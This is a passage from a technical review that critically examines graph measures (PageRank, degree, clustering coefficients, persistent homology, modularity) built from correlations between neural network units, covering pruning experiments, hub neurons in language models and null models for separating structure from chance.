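In the removal experiment from the first section, PageRank predicted the loss of accuracy on all three networks. Degree predicted it on MobileNetV2, but predicted the wrong direction on the Fashion-MNIST network and was uninformative for handwritten digits. At each step, Horta and colleagues deleted the unit with the highest score (or, in a separate run, the lowest) from the graph, set its weights and bias to zero in the network, and measured the accuracy. They suggest that PageRank could guide pruning, since removing a considerable number of low-scoring units reduced accuracy only slightly.

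Neither the 2021 paper nor the thesis mentions a run with units removed in random order. The gap between the two PageRank curves shows that the order matters, but not which end of the ranking is informative. If random removal did as much harm as removing the highest-scoring units first, PageRank would be useful for finding expendable units but not important ones.

A random order should also take the same number of units from each layer. The standard MobileNetV2 has 32 channels in its first layer and 1,280 in its last convolutional layer, so losing one early channel probably does more harm than losing one late channel. If centrality varies with depth, a ranking of all the units together may partly be a ranking of layers. It is unclear whether Horta and colleagues removed any of the ten output units. Removing one could ruin the predictions for a whole class, which would not show whether centrality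 identifies important hidden units.

### Why PageRank and degree should nearly agree

It is strange that PageRank succeeded where degree failed, because on this kind of graph the two are almost the same measure. Take away the random jumps by setting d to 1, and suppose that every unit's PageRank is its degree times some constant c. Then PR(j)/D(j) equals c for every neighbour, and the formula becomes:

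PR(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ × c = c × D(i)

So degree satisfies the formula exactly, and on a connected, undirected graph every other solution is a multiple of it. The column showing each unit's share of the total degree therefore also gives its PageRank without jumps. Adding the jumps swapped B and C, whose degrees were close, and didn't change the rest of the order. But on Fashion-MNIST, the two rankings led to opposite predictions about which units to keep.

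Horta and colleagues say that their results are not contradictory, since a unit with a low degree can still have a high PageRank. That is true in principle, but they do not report how often it happened or how strongly the two rankings correlated. Their drawing of the Fashion-MNIST graph makes the results harder to reconcile, because they observe that units with high PageRank seem to lie in dense regions, where one would also expect units with a high degree.

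Several things could separate the two rankings:

- *The damping factor.* Horta and colleagues do not state it. A low value means frequent jumps, which pull all the scores towards the average and leave more room for changes in the order.
- *Broken graphs.* The graph starts in one piece, but removing units can break it up. It follows from the formula that a separate piece with m of the N units holds exactly m/N of the total PageRank, however weak its edges are. Two units joined only to each other by an edge of 0.3 would be near the bottom by degree and exactly average by PageRank.
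- *Weights.* The paper adds up edge weights and the thesis counts edges. If the software used weights for one measure and counts for the other, the rankings could differ for that reason alone.
- *Direction.* Horta and colleagues stored their graphs in Neo4j, a database that gives every edge a direction. PageRank software for Neo4j follows those directions unless the user tells it not to. If each edge pointed from an earlier unit to a later one, the scores would pile up near the output, and removing the highest first would be disastrous on any network.

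The last of these would explain the results best, but it is a guess, and the dense regions in the drawing don't obviously fit it. The stopping rule is unlikely to be the cause. The calculation starts every unit at 1 and stops when no score changes by 0.001 or more in a step, but on a graph of 4,012 units the average final score should be about 0.00025. With the usual damping factor, the published formula would therefore stop while most of each score was still left over from the starting values. By then that remainder would be spread roughly in proportion to degree, so stopping early would bring the rankings closer together.

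The paper doesn't settle the matter. It would be easy to do so by publishing the damping factor and a scatter plot of the two scores. Until someone does, the success of PageRank is a result about the units that the software ranked highly, and nobody can say with confidence what those units had in common. (A later section describes PageRank scores on networks with verified behaviour.)

### Highly correlated units that do not matter

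All these experiments rest on the assumption that a unit with many strong correlations is likely to be important, but this can be badly wrong. Suppose every unit in a layer responds to the brightness of the picture, which has a variance of 1, and all but one also respond to a separate signal of their own, each with a variance of 4. Then two ordinary units have a correlation of 1/5 = 0.2, while the unit that responds only to brightness has a correlation of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with each of the others.

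With Horta and colleagues' cut-off of 0.3, the graph becomes a star in which the brightness unit has an edge to every other unit and the others have no edges among themselves. The brightness unit ranks first by degree, PageRank and betweenness because it has no information of its own. If the classes don't differ in brightness, removing this unit might not affect the network's performance.

The other problem is near-copies, mentioned in the first section. Suppose five units are nearly identical, with correlations of 0.9 between them, so that together the other four add 3.6 to each unit's degree. If a researcher removes one and recalculates, that contribution falls to 2.7. After two more removals it is 0.9, and the procedure will probably move on to other units before it reaches the last copy. Removing the units with the highest degree first then leaves at least one of each kind, while starting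 with the lowest removes the units that have no copies. That would produce the reversal on Fashion-MNIST. Horta and colleagues delete each unit from the graph before repeating the procedure, which suggests that they recalculated, although they don't say so outright. A later section describes a community in Llama in which researchers measured redundancy directly.

Some pruning methods depend on the same assumption. In *Effective Fine-Tuning with Eigenvector Centrality Based Pruning*, Chowdhury, Katlariwala and Kashyap (2025) build a graph of the neurons in a layer, weighting each edge by the cosine similarity of the two neurons' incoming weights. They score each neuron by its eigenvector centrality, which is proportional to the weighted sum of its neighbours' scores, and remove the lowest-scoring neurons, for example the bottom 20 per cent. They describe these neurons as often peripheral or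 redundant. But two neurons with similar incoming weights compute similar things, so the redundant neurons in this graph should be the most central ones, which the method keeps.

Chowdhury and colleagues pruned and fine-tuned VGGNet, an image classifier, on pictures of flowers. They report an accuracy of 48 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the baseline. The gain is large, but it doesn't show that the centrality ranking is useful, because a smaller layer may suit a small dataset whichever neurons are removed, and the remaining neurons can relearn during fine-tuning. A better test would compare the pruned network with one that had lost its most central neurons, or the same number chosen at random.

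### Hub neurons in language models

The most striking removal results come from language models. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) correlate units across the tokens of a single text. Each unit is one entry in the list of activations that a layer passes to the next. This list has 896 entries in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 5,120 in the largest they tested. They call the units with the highest degree "hubs".

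The hubs were remarkably stable. Of the 50 units with the highest degree in the average graph, nearly 40 were hubs in the graph of every individual text. Zheng and colleagues then set 1 per cent of the units in a middle layer to zero at every token and gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. This experiment has the random control that the image classifiers lacked, as well as a comparison with the most active units:

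| Units set to zero | Drop in accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Random 1% | Less than 1% |
| Most active 1% | At least 20%, but less than for hubs |
| Highest-degree 1% | 45.4% to 69.8%, depending on the model |

Nine units are enough to do this to the smallest model. The damage also grew steadily with model size. It looks as though every model ended up guessing, so the more accurate ones lost more. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent. If the drops are relative, a model that falls from 80 per cent to guessing has lost 69 per cent of its accuracy, and one that falls from 46 per cent has lost 46 per cent. The trend therefore probably doesn't mean that larger models depend more on their hubs.

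This is good evidence that degree can identify units a language model needs to function, but much weaker evidence about knowledge of a particular task. If a unit is a hub for every text, its being a hub doesn't help distinguish law from physics, and a model reduced to guessing has lost more than its knowledge of one subject. The hubs might carry a signal that all later layers use. Their typical values might also just be far from zero, so that setting them to zero would give later layers an input unlike anything in training. Replacing each hub's activation with its average would help separate these explanations.

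Zheng and colleagues did find one unit with a more specific effect, though by intervention rather than by its degree. They fixed individual units at values from −2 to 2 and counted how many answers changed. Fixing one unit in the twelfth layer of the smallest model changed 3.57 times as many answers in science and engineering as in social science. A search through many units is bound to turn up an extreme case, and if the model's confidence is lower on science questions, almost any disturbance will change more of those answers. The unit would need to be tested on new questions.

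In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) look for key neurons using independent component analysis rather than a centrality score. This method, borrowed from brain imaging, treats the recorded activations as mixtures of a few independent signals. The neurons with the largest shares of a signal form a "functional network". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 for each task and switched off ten of these networks, which together contained less than 2 per cent of the 9,216 neurons studied. For comparison, they also switched off a random 15 per cent of the neurons.

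| Task | Normal accuracy | Random 15% off | Ten networks off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| News topics (AG News) | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Matching questions (QQP) | 87.6% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 79.4% | 79.4% | 73.8% |

When Liu and colleagues switched off the ten networks one at a time on the news task, four of them each lowered accuracy by more than 15 percentage points, and the other six each lowered it by less than 2.5. Size didn't explain the difference, since switching off one network of 15 neurons reduced accuracy to 67.5 per cent, while switching off another of 15 left it at 84.8. The ten networks have 366 members in total but fewer than 185 different neurons, so they must overlap heavily. A few shared neurons might account for most of the lost accuracy.

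In the larger Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy on news topics fell from 71.9 per cent to zero. Random guessing among the four topics would be right a quarter of the time, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers. Like Zheng and colleagues' hubs, these neurons are vital to producing text in general rather than to this task in particular.

Liu and colleagues' random control switches off a generous number of neurons but doesn't match them to the networks' neurons by how much their activations vary. In the calculation they describe, more variable neurons get larger entries in each network, so the threshold will tend to select them. Switching off the same number of the most variable neurons would show whether grouping neurons into networks adds anything.

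### Centrality, activation size and gradients

Pruning allows a fairer comparison between centrality and simpler scores, because every method can remove the same number of units. An early example for language models is *LLM-Rank* (Hoffmann, Budhathoki and Kleindessner, 2024), which is based on PageRank. It uses a weight graph whose edges point from each layer to the next, so the link between PageRank and degree no longer holds. Its random jumps are more likely to land on units with large activations, instead of treating all units equally, so the score already includes activation size.

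Hoffmann and colleagues first tried the method on four small fully connected image classifiers. The table gives the average share of the original accuracy that survived:

| Units removed | PageRank | Activation size | Weight size | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.7% | 88.4% | 90.3% | 85.4% |
| 30% | 66.3% | 65.3% | 64.0% | 53.9% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 44.4% | 41.3% | 32.9% |

PageRank clearly beats random removal, but so do the scores that need no graph. At 30 and 50 per cent pruning, its lead over activation size is a percentage point or less. For the language model Open-LLaMA-3b-v2, Hoffmann and colleagues report that PageRank gave better results than weight size or SliceGPT, a specialised pruning method, at four of the five pruning levels. They did not include activation size in that comparison, although it was the closest competitor on the small networks.

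Zheng and colleagues also tested pruning by switching off the units with the lowest degree in one middle layer. The model with 1.5 billion parameters lost 2.86 per cent of its accuracy on MMLU when they removed a tenth of the units, and 11.73 per cent when they removed a quarter. With a quarter removed, it still scored over 51 per cent, against 30 per cent when they chose the units with WANDA, a pruning method that uses activations. However, WANDA is designed to remove individual weights, so removing whole units may understate how well it works. The experiment again lacks a comparison with removing units in random order, which matters here because removing random units did almost no harm in the hub experiment.

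Activation size may be too easy a baseline to beat in any case. In the trial by Shilov and colleagues described earlier, groups of units chosen by activation times gradient passed on 9.9 per cent of held-out prompts, against 2.7 per cent for activation alone. Refining the activation-only score barely helped. Multiplying each activation by the size of the unit's outgoing weights gave 2.74 per cent, and standardising the activations gave 2.53. Changing what the gradient measured lowered the pass rate only slightly, to 8.88 and 8.74 per cent for the two alternatives.

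Shilov and colleagues were choosing units to build a graph, not ranking them within one, so these figures don't show how well a centrality score would have done. But they suggest that a gradient is a much harder baseline to beat than activation size. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report removing the units with the highest gradient scores, so a researcher might find the same vital units, or better ones, without building a graph.

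## Clustering coefficient and measures of the whole graph

Centrality scores rank single units. Other measures describe how tightly a unit's neighbors are linked to each other, or summarize a whole graph in one number. The clustering coefficient can do both. Despite its name, it is largely unrelated to clustering algorithms such as Louvain, which sort units into groups. A graph in which every unit is linked to every other has the highest possible clustering coefficient, 1, but no separate communities.

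### Counting triangles

The local clustering coefficient of a unit is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are themselves linked:

C(i) = T / [k(k − 1)/2]

Here k is the number of neighbours of unit i, and T is the number of edges between those neighbours. Each of these edges completes a triangle with i.

In the four-unit graph from the first section, B's neighbours are A, C and the sandal unit. Of the three pairs they form, only A and the sandal unit are linked, so B's clustering coefficient is 1/3. A and the sandal unit each have two neighbours, which are linked to each other, so both have a coefficient of 1. C has only one neighbour, so it has no pairs of neighbours.

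The average over all units depends on how we treat units like C. *Clustering coefficients for correlation networks* (Masuda, Sakaki and colleagues, 2018) leaves them out, which gives 0.78 for this graph. *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems* (Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš, 2012) counts their coefficients as zero, which gives 0.58.

There are also several weighted versions. These are B's scores under the three that Masuda and colleagues compare:

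| Version | Calculation for B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 1 / 3 | 0.33 |
| Weights of B's own edges | (0.8 + 0.5) / (1.2 + 1.3 + 0.9) | 0.38 |
| Geometric mean of all three edges | ∛(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6) / (3 × 0.8) | 0.26 |
| Product of all three edges | (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.92) | 0.33 |

The version that uses only B's own edges ignores how strongly the two neighbours are linked to each other. The other two versions have the graph's heaviest weight, 0.8, in the denominator, so a change to one edge elsewhere can change B's score.

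*Functional Network* interprets high clustering as a sign of specialised groups whose units encode similar features. It also links high clustering to redundancy, and therefore to fault tolerance.

### Paths, small worlds, motifs and holes

The distance between two units is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. In the four-unit graph, four pairs are one step apart and two pairs are two steps apart, so the average shortest path length is (4 × 1 + 2 × 2)/6 = 1.33. Global efficiency is the average of 1 divided by the distance over all pairs, which gives (4 × 1 + 2 × 1/2)/6 = 0.83. The usual interpretation of short paths and high efficiency, that information passes quickly between distant parts of a network, is doubtful in a co-activation graph for the same reason as with betweenness.

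A small-world network combines high clustering with short paths. The usual measure compares it with a random graph that has the same number of nodes and edges:

σ = (C / C_random) / (L / L_random)

C is the average clustering coefficient and L is the average shortest path length. A graph with σ above 1 counts as small-world, which is supposed to indicate specialised groups with fast communication between them.

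Motifs are small patterns of edges that occur more often in a given graph than in random graphs, and researchers sometimes treat them as building blocks of computation. In an undirected graph, three connected units can form only an open path or a triangle, so counting three-unit motifs gives little information beyond the clustering coefficient.

Persistent homology links all pairs of units within a certain distance and records the "birth" and "death" of each topological hole as that limit rises. It therefore doesn't require a single cut-off. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a survey, describes a graph in which the distance between two units is 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation. Suppose four units form a ring in which neighbours have a correlation of 0.5 and opposite units a correlation of 0.2. The neighbours are then 0.5 apart and the opposite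 units 0.8 apart. The ring appears at a limit of 0.5, with a hole in the middle. At 0.8 the opposite units become linked, and the resulting triangles fill the hole. It is much less clear what a hole means for the computation. *Functional Network* suggests that loops may relate to how a network codes features, but does not test this.

### Triangles that arithmetic guarantees

Clustering is problematic to measure in a correlation graph because two units that both correlate strongly with a third must also correlate with each other. Friendship networks do not have this problem, since two people who share a friend may be strangers.

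Call the correlations of unit i with units j and l r₁ and r₂, and the correlation between j and l r₃. The partial correlation, which measures how closely j and l go together after an adjustment for i, is:

partial correlation = (r₃ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Like any correlation, it can't be lower than −1. Rearranging gives a lower limit for r₃:

r₃ ≥ r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If r₁ and r₂ both equal r, the right-hand side becomes r² − (1 − r²) = 2r² − 1, which exceeds 0.3 when r is above √0.65, or about 0.806. So if i has a correlation of 0.81 or more with both j and l, the correlation between j and l must exceed 0.3, and the three units must form a triangle in a graph with Horta and colleagues' cut-off of 0.3. The limit also applies to Spearman correlations, because they are ordinary correlations between ranks.

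| Correlation of i with both j and l | Lowest possible correlation between j and l | Correlation if j and l are related only through i |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.55 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Many edges in a real graph are weaker than 0.81, so only some of the triangles are mathematically guaranteed. The last column shows that weaker edges can also produce triangles. If j and l are related only through i, their partial correlation is zero and r₃ equals r₁r₂, so two edges of 0.55 are enough to put the third just above the cut-off.

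Hlinka and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They simulated 100 nodes and wired each pair together with a probability of 10 per cent. Each node's next value depended on its own current value, those of the nodes wired to it, and noise. They correlated the nodes' values over 300 time steps and kept just enough of the strongest correlations to make the correlation graph as dense as the wiring.

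| | Random wiring | Correlation graph |
|---|---|---|
| Average clustering coefficient | 0.108 | 0.236 |
| Average shortest path length | 2.16 | 2.31 |

The correlation graph has a small-world coefficient σ of 2.04, although the wiring has no small-world structure. In a wider set of simulations, σ was above 1 for the vast majority of settings and sometimes reached the hundreds. It still reached about 10 among connected graphs alone. Nearly all of the excess over 1 came from clustering, and this excess generally grew as the cut-off rose.

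Masuda and colleagues propose a clustering coefficient that replaces r₃ with the partial correlation. With this change, i scores 0 instead of 1 when j and l are related only through it. But the correction is incomplete, because when r₁ = r₂ = 0.6 and r₃ = 0.36, i scores 0 while j and l still score about 0.51 each. Masuda and colleagues designed the measure for brain scans, and none of the neural network studies in this section uses it.

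The cut-off can also produce other familiar network properties. *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks* (2019) finds that when edge weights are normally distributed with a simple correlation structure, dropping the weak edges produces many of the properties associated with complex networks. In *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023), a review of fields from genetics to finance, Masuda, Boyd and colleagues warn about thresholding in general and recommend comparison with suitable null models, which the next section describes.

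### Small-world values in trained classifiers

*Functional Network* reports small-world structure in fully connected image classifiers. The study covers three datasets and four architectures, with ten networks trained from different starting weights for each combination. Each graph keeps 2.5 per cent of the possible edges between hidden units. The small-world coefficient σ was between 3.0 and 5.0 for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and between 1.6 and 2.6 for Fashion-MNIST. The paper concludes that the networks are organised like the brain and transmit information efficiently.

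That conclusion is too strong, because randomly wired systems can produce values in the same range and the paper doesn't compare its networks with untrained ones. Using absolute correlations doesn't avoid the forced triangles, because reversing the sign of a unit's activations leaves every absolute correlation unchanged. Hlinka and colleagues' simulations show that a σ above 1 is weak evidence, but they don't show how large σ would be in an untrained image classifier, because the simulated systems weren't image classifiers.

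The paper's other experiment is more informative because it compares networks. For each architecture, it included 20 plain networks, 20 trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, and 20 trained with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network during training. At equal density, dropout raised the clustering coefficient and lengthened the paths, while batch normalisation did the opposite. Both methods improved the median test accuracy, so a higher clustering coefficient isn't a sign of a better network.

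Even the difference between the groups might partly reflect forced triangles. If dropout makes the strongest correlations stronger, it will raise the clustering coefficient for that reason alone. The paper links the higher clustering to robustness, but its evidence on robustness comes from earlier studies rather than from measurements of these networks.

### Activation pattern graphs during training

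A graph measure that tracks learning should change as a network improves. Mostafa and Mondal (2021), in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, looked for such changes in 20 snapshots of each network during training. For every snapshot and layer, they built an "activation pattern graph":

1. For each class, find the 50 units with the highest average activation.
2. For each pair among those 50, calculate the share of the class's pictures on which both units exceed their own averages for the class.
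3. Add up these shares over all the classes to get the edge weights.

They then treated each class's 50 units as a community, allowed communities to overlap, and calculated the modularity. They also calculated an entropy for each unit, which measures how widely its non-zero activations are spread over a set of bins:

H = −Σ h log h

Here h is the share of activations in each bin, and the network's entropy is the sum over all its units. The table shows how both measures correlate with training accuracy over the snapshots. As a control, Mostafa and Mondal trained two networks on pictures with randomised labels.

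| Dataset | Final training accuracy | Modularity, layer 1 | Modularity, layer 2 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 0.36 | 0.77 | −0.87 |
| Digits, random labels | 12.4% | −0.63 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.8% | 0.56 | 0.78 | −0.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random labels | 11.0% | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.57 |

Modularity tends to rise with accuracy when the labels are real, but much of this rise comes from how the method builds the graph. As written, the formula allows an edge only between two units on the same class's list of 50. If the lists of ten classes shared no units, the graph would split into ten separate pieces and have a modularity of about 0.9, whatever else the units did. Rising modularity may therefore reflect little more than a decrease in overlap between the lists, which a researcher can count without a graph. In the first layer of the digit network,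 the number of units on exactly one list rose from 110 to 156 over the snapshots.

Entropy has the strongest correlations with accuracy, and it isn't a graph measure. It looks at each unit separately and uses no edges.

Any quantity that moves steadily during training will correlate with accuracy, so the control is important. The control here is not very helpful, because the networks with random labels barely learned anything and their accuracy showed little trend. A network trained for long enough to memorise random labels would be a better control, because it would reach high training accuracy without learning anything that applies to new pictures.

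Entropy also tracks accuracy much less well within single classes. On CIFAR-10 the overall correlation is −0.95, but Mostafa and Mondal find a positive correlation for seven of the ten classes. They attribute this to the network's failure to separate the classes, since it reached only 46 per cent training accuracy. Entropy can apparently follow overall accuracy closely and still be of very little use for identifying which classes a network has learned.

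### Holes and the gap between training and test accuracy

Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, tried to predict the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. They correlated the units' activations on the training data and used persistent homology to find the holes. Their two measures are "life", the average of death minus birth, and "midlife", the average of the point halfway between them. The hole in the four-unit ring has a life of 0.3 and a midlife of 0.65. The prediction is a simple linear formula:

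predicted gap = c₁ × life + c₂ × midlife + c₃

(In the paper, the formula for the distance between two units is the correlation itself, which would link the least similar units first. The text describes linking the most similar ones, so this is probably a slip.)

Corneanu and colleagues tested networks on object recognition, facial movements and semantic segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel. To vary the gap, they trained networks on all, half or 30 per cent of the available data. On average, life had a correlation of −0.76 with the gap and midlife a correlation of 0.82. When they predicted each result from all the others, the average error was 8.45 percentage points for objects, 5.52 for facial movements and 4.60 for segmentation.

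Their claim that this is as accurate as a labelled test set is hard to accept. With 10,000 labelled pictures, the standard error of an accuracy estimate is at most half a percentage point. Fitting the formula also requires other networks whose test performance is already known.

In a harder test that left out a whole dataset, the average error rose for all four architectures, from 4.9 to 8.2 points for ResNet-18 and from 9.5 to 15.1 for a small convolutional network. The worst single figure was 22.5. The formula may therefore partly depend on features of particular datasets. Corneanu and colleagues also don't report how well a simpler guess would do, such as the average gap for networks trained on the same amount of data.

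Ballester and colleagues predicted the gap on two computer vision problems with what they call competitive accuracy. Among their networks of equal depth, a smaller gap was associated with later average deaths, whereas in Corneanu and colleagues' results it was associated with a lower midlife. Both can be true if the holes also form earlier, but a rule from one group of networks needs checking before it is applied to another. Ballester and colleagues leave open which distance between units is best and how to sample units when the network is too large to analyse in full.

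### Predicting how hard a text is for a language model

Zheng and colleagues made the strongest predictions. They built one graph per text, of the same kind as in their hub experiments, and used it to predict a language model's perplexity on that text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, so a model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

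They used about 10,000 texts per model, trained a predictor on 80 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. The predictor was either linear or a small neural network, and received either the full table of correlations or the activations. The table gives R², the share of the variation in perplexity that each predictor accounts for:

| Model | Activations, linear | Activations, small network | Graph, linear | Graph, small network |
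|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

R² was still above 0.6 with only the strongest 1 per cent of edges. The middle layers gave the best predictions. The method also worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

The comparison with activations is somewhat unfair, because one layer of GPT-2 has 768 units but 294,528 different pairs of units, so the graph predictor has far more inputs. The results come from texts the predictor hasn't seen, so it isn't just memorising the training texts, but its advantage may not come from anything network scientists would call structure.

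Text length could also contribute. The texts had between 256 and 1,024 tokens, and chance correlations between unrelated units are about twice as large at 256 tokens as at 1,024, so the graph contains information about length. Longer texts also tend to have lower perplexity because their later tokens have more context. Zheng and colleagues do not report how well length alone predicts perplexity.

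All the graphs for a given predictor come from one trained model, so a high R² means that the graph indicates which texts this model does poorly on. It doesn't indicate how capable the model is or what training changed, and there is no untrained model for comparison.

### Knowledge of a task, or only signs of training

A single number such as σ can't show which classes a network distinguishes. Readers can at most compare its value across tasks, and the similar ranges for handwritten digits and colour photographs suggest that it would be a poor guide to the task. The clearest differences in *Functional Network* came from the training method. The paper grouped networks by topology, and the groups matched plain training, dropout and batch normalisation, which test accuracy alone could not separate.

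The full table of correlations contains information about subject matter. Zheng and colleagues used it to predict which of ten academic subjects a question belonged to, and did 9.39 per cent better on average than with activations. The average graphs for mathematics, physics and engineering had correlations above 0.98 with one another, but below 0.95 with law. The predictor's input identifies the units that each edge joins, but a clustering coefficient discards this information.

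Some of this information probably describes the text more than the model. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained predictors to match the graphs that two different models produced for the same text. For GPT-2 and Pythia, the predictors scored 92 on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect matching gives 100. Since graphs from two separately trained models can be matched this well, much of the variation between graphs must come from the text that both models read.

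None of these studies isolates the contribution of the clustering coefficient. Mostafa and Mondal measured modularity, Corneanu and colleagues measured holes, and Zheng and colleagues say they have not yet identified motifs, small-world structure or modularity in their graphs. *Functional Network* measured the clustering coefficient, but dropout and batch normalisation changed path length and efficiency along with it. A direct test could use Zheng and colleagues' data to predict perplexity from text length and average correlation, then add the clustering coefficient to see whether the prediction improves.

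## Telling structure from chance

A small-world coefficient of 3 or a division into four communities means little until a researcher runs the same calculation on data without the structure in question. A null model supplies such data by keeping some properties of the real network and randomising the rest. If the measure is about the same on both, the properties that the null model keeps are enough to explain its value.

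The usual procedure is to generate many randomised versions, apply the same measure to each, and calculate:

p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of randomised versions, and r is the number that score at least as well as the real network. With 50 versions, p can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02. A low p is evidence against the explanation that this null model represents, but other explanations may still hold. The choice of null model therefore matters more than the number of randomised versions.

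### Five null models

| Null model | What it keeps | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Activations permuted across inputs | Each unit's own activations | Chance correlations from too few inputs |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the inputs | Similar inputs, or the architecture |
| Weights shuffled within each layer | Each layer's set of weights | The mix of large and small weights |
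| Random graph with the same degrees | Each unit's degree | A few highly connected units |
| Random groups of the same size and layer | The trained network and the group sizes | Effects that any such group would have |

Permuting the activations is the easiest test to pass. The researcher shuffles each unit's list of activations separately, which destroys every relationship between units. With 10,000 pictures, the correlations left after shuffling would almost certainly all fall below Horta and colleagues' cut-off of 0.3. Any trained network, and most untrained ones, would look structured by comparison.

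Shuffling only within each class is a stricter test. The correlation between the sole and heel detectors in the earlier example would remain after this shuffle, because it depends only on whether the picture shows a shoe. If a graph's communities also remain, the classes alone can explain them. Text needs another adjustment, because neighbouring tokens are related. Masuda and colleagues' review of correlation networks describes a method for time series that joins the end of each series to its beginning and rotates each ring by a random amount. This keeps the order within each series but breaks the links between different series, and it should work for activations recorded token by token.

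The graph of an untrained network given the same inputs as the trained one shows how much structure the inputs and the architecture produce without learning. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoder features from language models with random weights can get interpretability scores similar to those from a trained model. One possible reason is that a random network preserves or amplifies sparse structure already present in the text. The group of features for code and mathematics in Gemma-2-2b might therefore have a counterpart in an untrained copy of the model.

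Researchers can also randomise the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the random versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. A community of features with sensible labels is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder found the model's own concepts.

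### Why modularity's null model suits correlations badly

Modularity has a null model built in, the random graph with the same degrees. For a single pair of units, it expects an edge weight of:

expected weight = D(i) × D(j) / 2L

Modularity usually compares the edge weight between units i and j with the weight expected by chance, D(i)D(j)/2L, where D(i) is the degree of unit i and L is the total edge weight. This formula makes sense for friendships, since two people with many friends are more likely to know each other by chance. It makes less sense for correlations because, as *Community detection for correlation matrices* (MacMahon and Garlaschelli, 2013) points out, the expected correlation would be zero for every pair if the activations were unrelated. A unit has a high degree in a correlation graph because of the correlations that the researcher wants to explain.

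Suppose ten units form a group of eight and a group of two, with a correlation of 0.5 between units in the same group and zero between units in different groups. Each unit in the large group then has a degree of 3.5 and each unit in the small group has a degree of 0.5, so the degrees add up to 29.

| Pair of units | Correlation | Expected by modularity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the group of eight | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
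| Both in the group of two | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| One in each group | 0 | 0.06 | −0.06 |

The units are equally correlated in both groups, but a pair in the large group adds only about a sixth as much to the score. If the correlations in that group varied a little, pairs near 0.4 would lower the score, which would favor splitting the group. The largest community can therefore be the hardest to detect, whereas the resolution limit affects small ones. The bias disappears when all communities have the same size and correlations. A resolution parameter does not remove the bias, because it multiplies every expected value by the same factor.

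MacMahon and Garlaschelli propose three replacements. The simplest expects a correlation of zero between any two different units. The second also allows for noise from a limited number of inputs. It splits the correlation matrix into patterns of shared variation, each with an eigenvalue that measures its strength, and treats a pattern as noise if its eigenvalue is no higher than:

λ₊ = (1 + √(N/T))²

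N is the number of units and T is the number of inputs. For the 4,012 units of Horta and colleagues' MobileNetV2 and 10,000 test pictures, the limit is about 2.7. A group of 20 units with pairwise correlations of only 0.1 has an eigenvalue of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, which is above the limit, so it would count as structure.

The third replacement also removes the strongest pattern, on the assumption that it affects all units together. In an image classifier, this pattern might be the picture's brightness. Removing it keeps the algorithm from putting every unit in one community, but could also discard something the network learned.

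The second and third replacements require more inputs than units. Most of Zheng and colleagues' graphs of language models would not meet this requirement, because they are built from correlations among up to 5,120 units across the 256 to 1,024 tokens of a single text. The formulas also apply to the full correlation matrix, whereas Horta and colleagues discard every correlation below 0.3. For a graph like theirs, it is safer to generate random correlation matrices and turn them into graphs using the same steps as for the real matrix.

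The H-Q-S algorithm, named after Hirschberger, Qi and Steuer, can generate random covariance matrices that keep the average and spread of the real covariances. Unlike random graphs with the same degrees, these matrices contain the forced triangles described in the previous section. *Unraveling Spurious Properties of Interaction Networks with Tailored Random Networks* (2012) similarly builds its comparison graphs from independent random series.

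The choice between these null models can decide the result. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) introduces a version of the same-degrees model that produces valid correlation matrices. The matrices this model expects reflect only how strongly each node correlates with the rest overall, yet the paper found significant communities in them for every dataset when it used the H-Q-S null model. With MacMahon and Garlaschelli's third null model, none of the five real correlation matrices in the paper had significant communities. A claim of "significant" communities is therefore incomplete without the name of the null model.

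### Shuffled weights and clusterable networks

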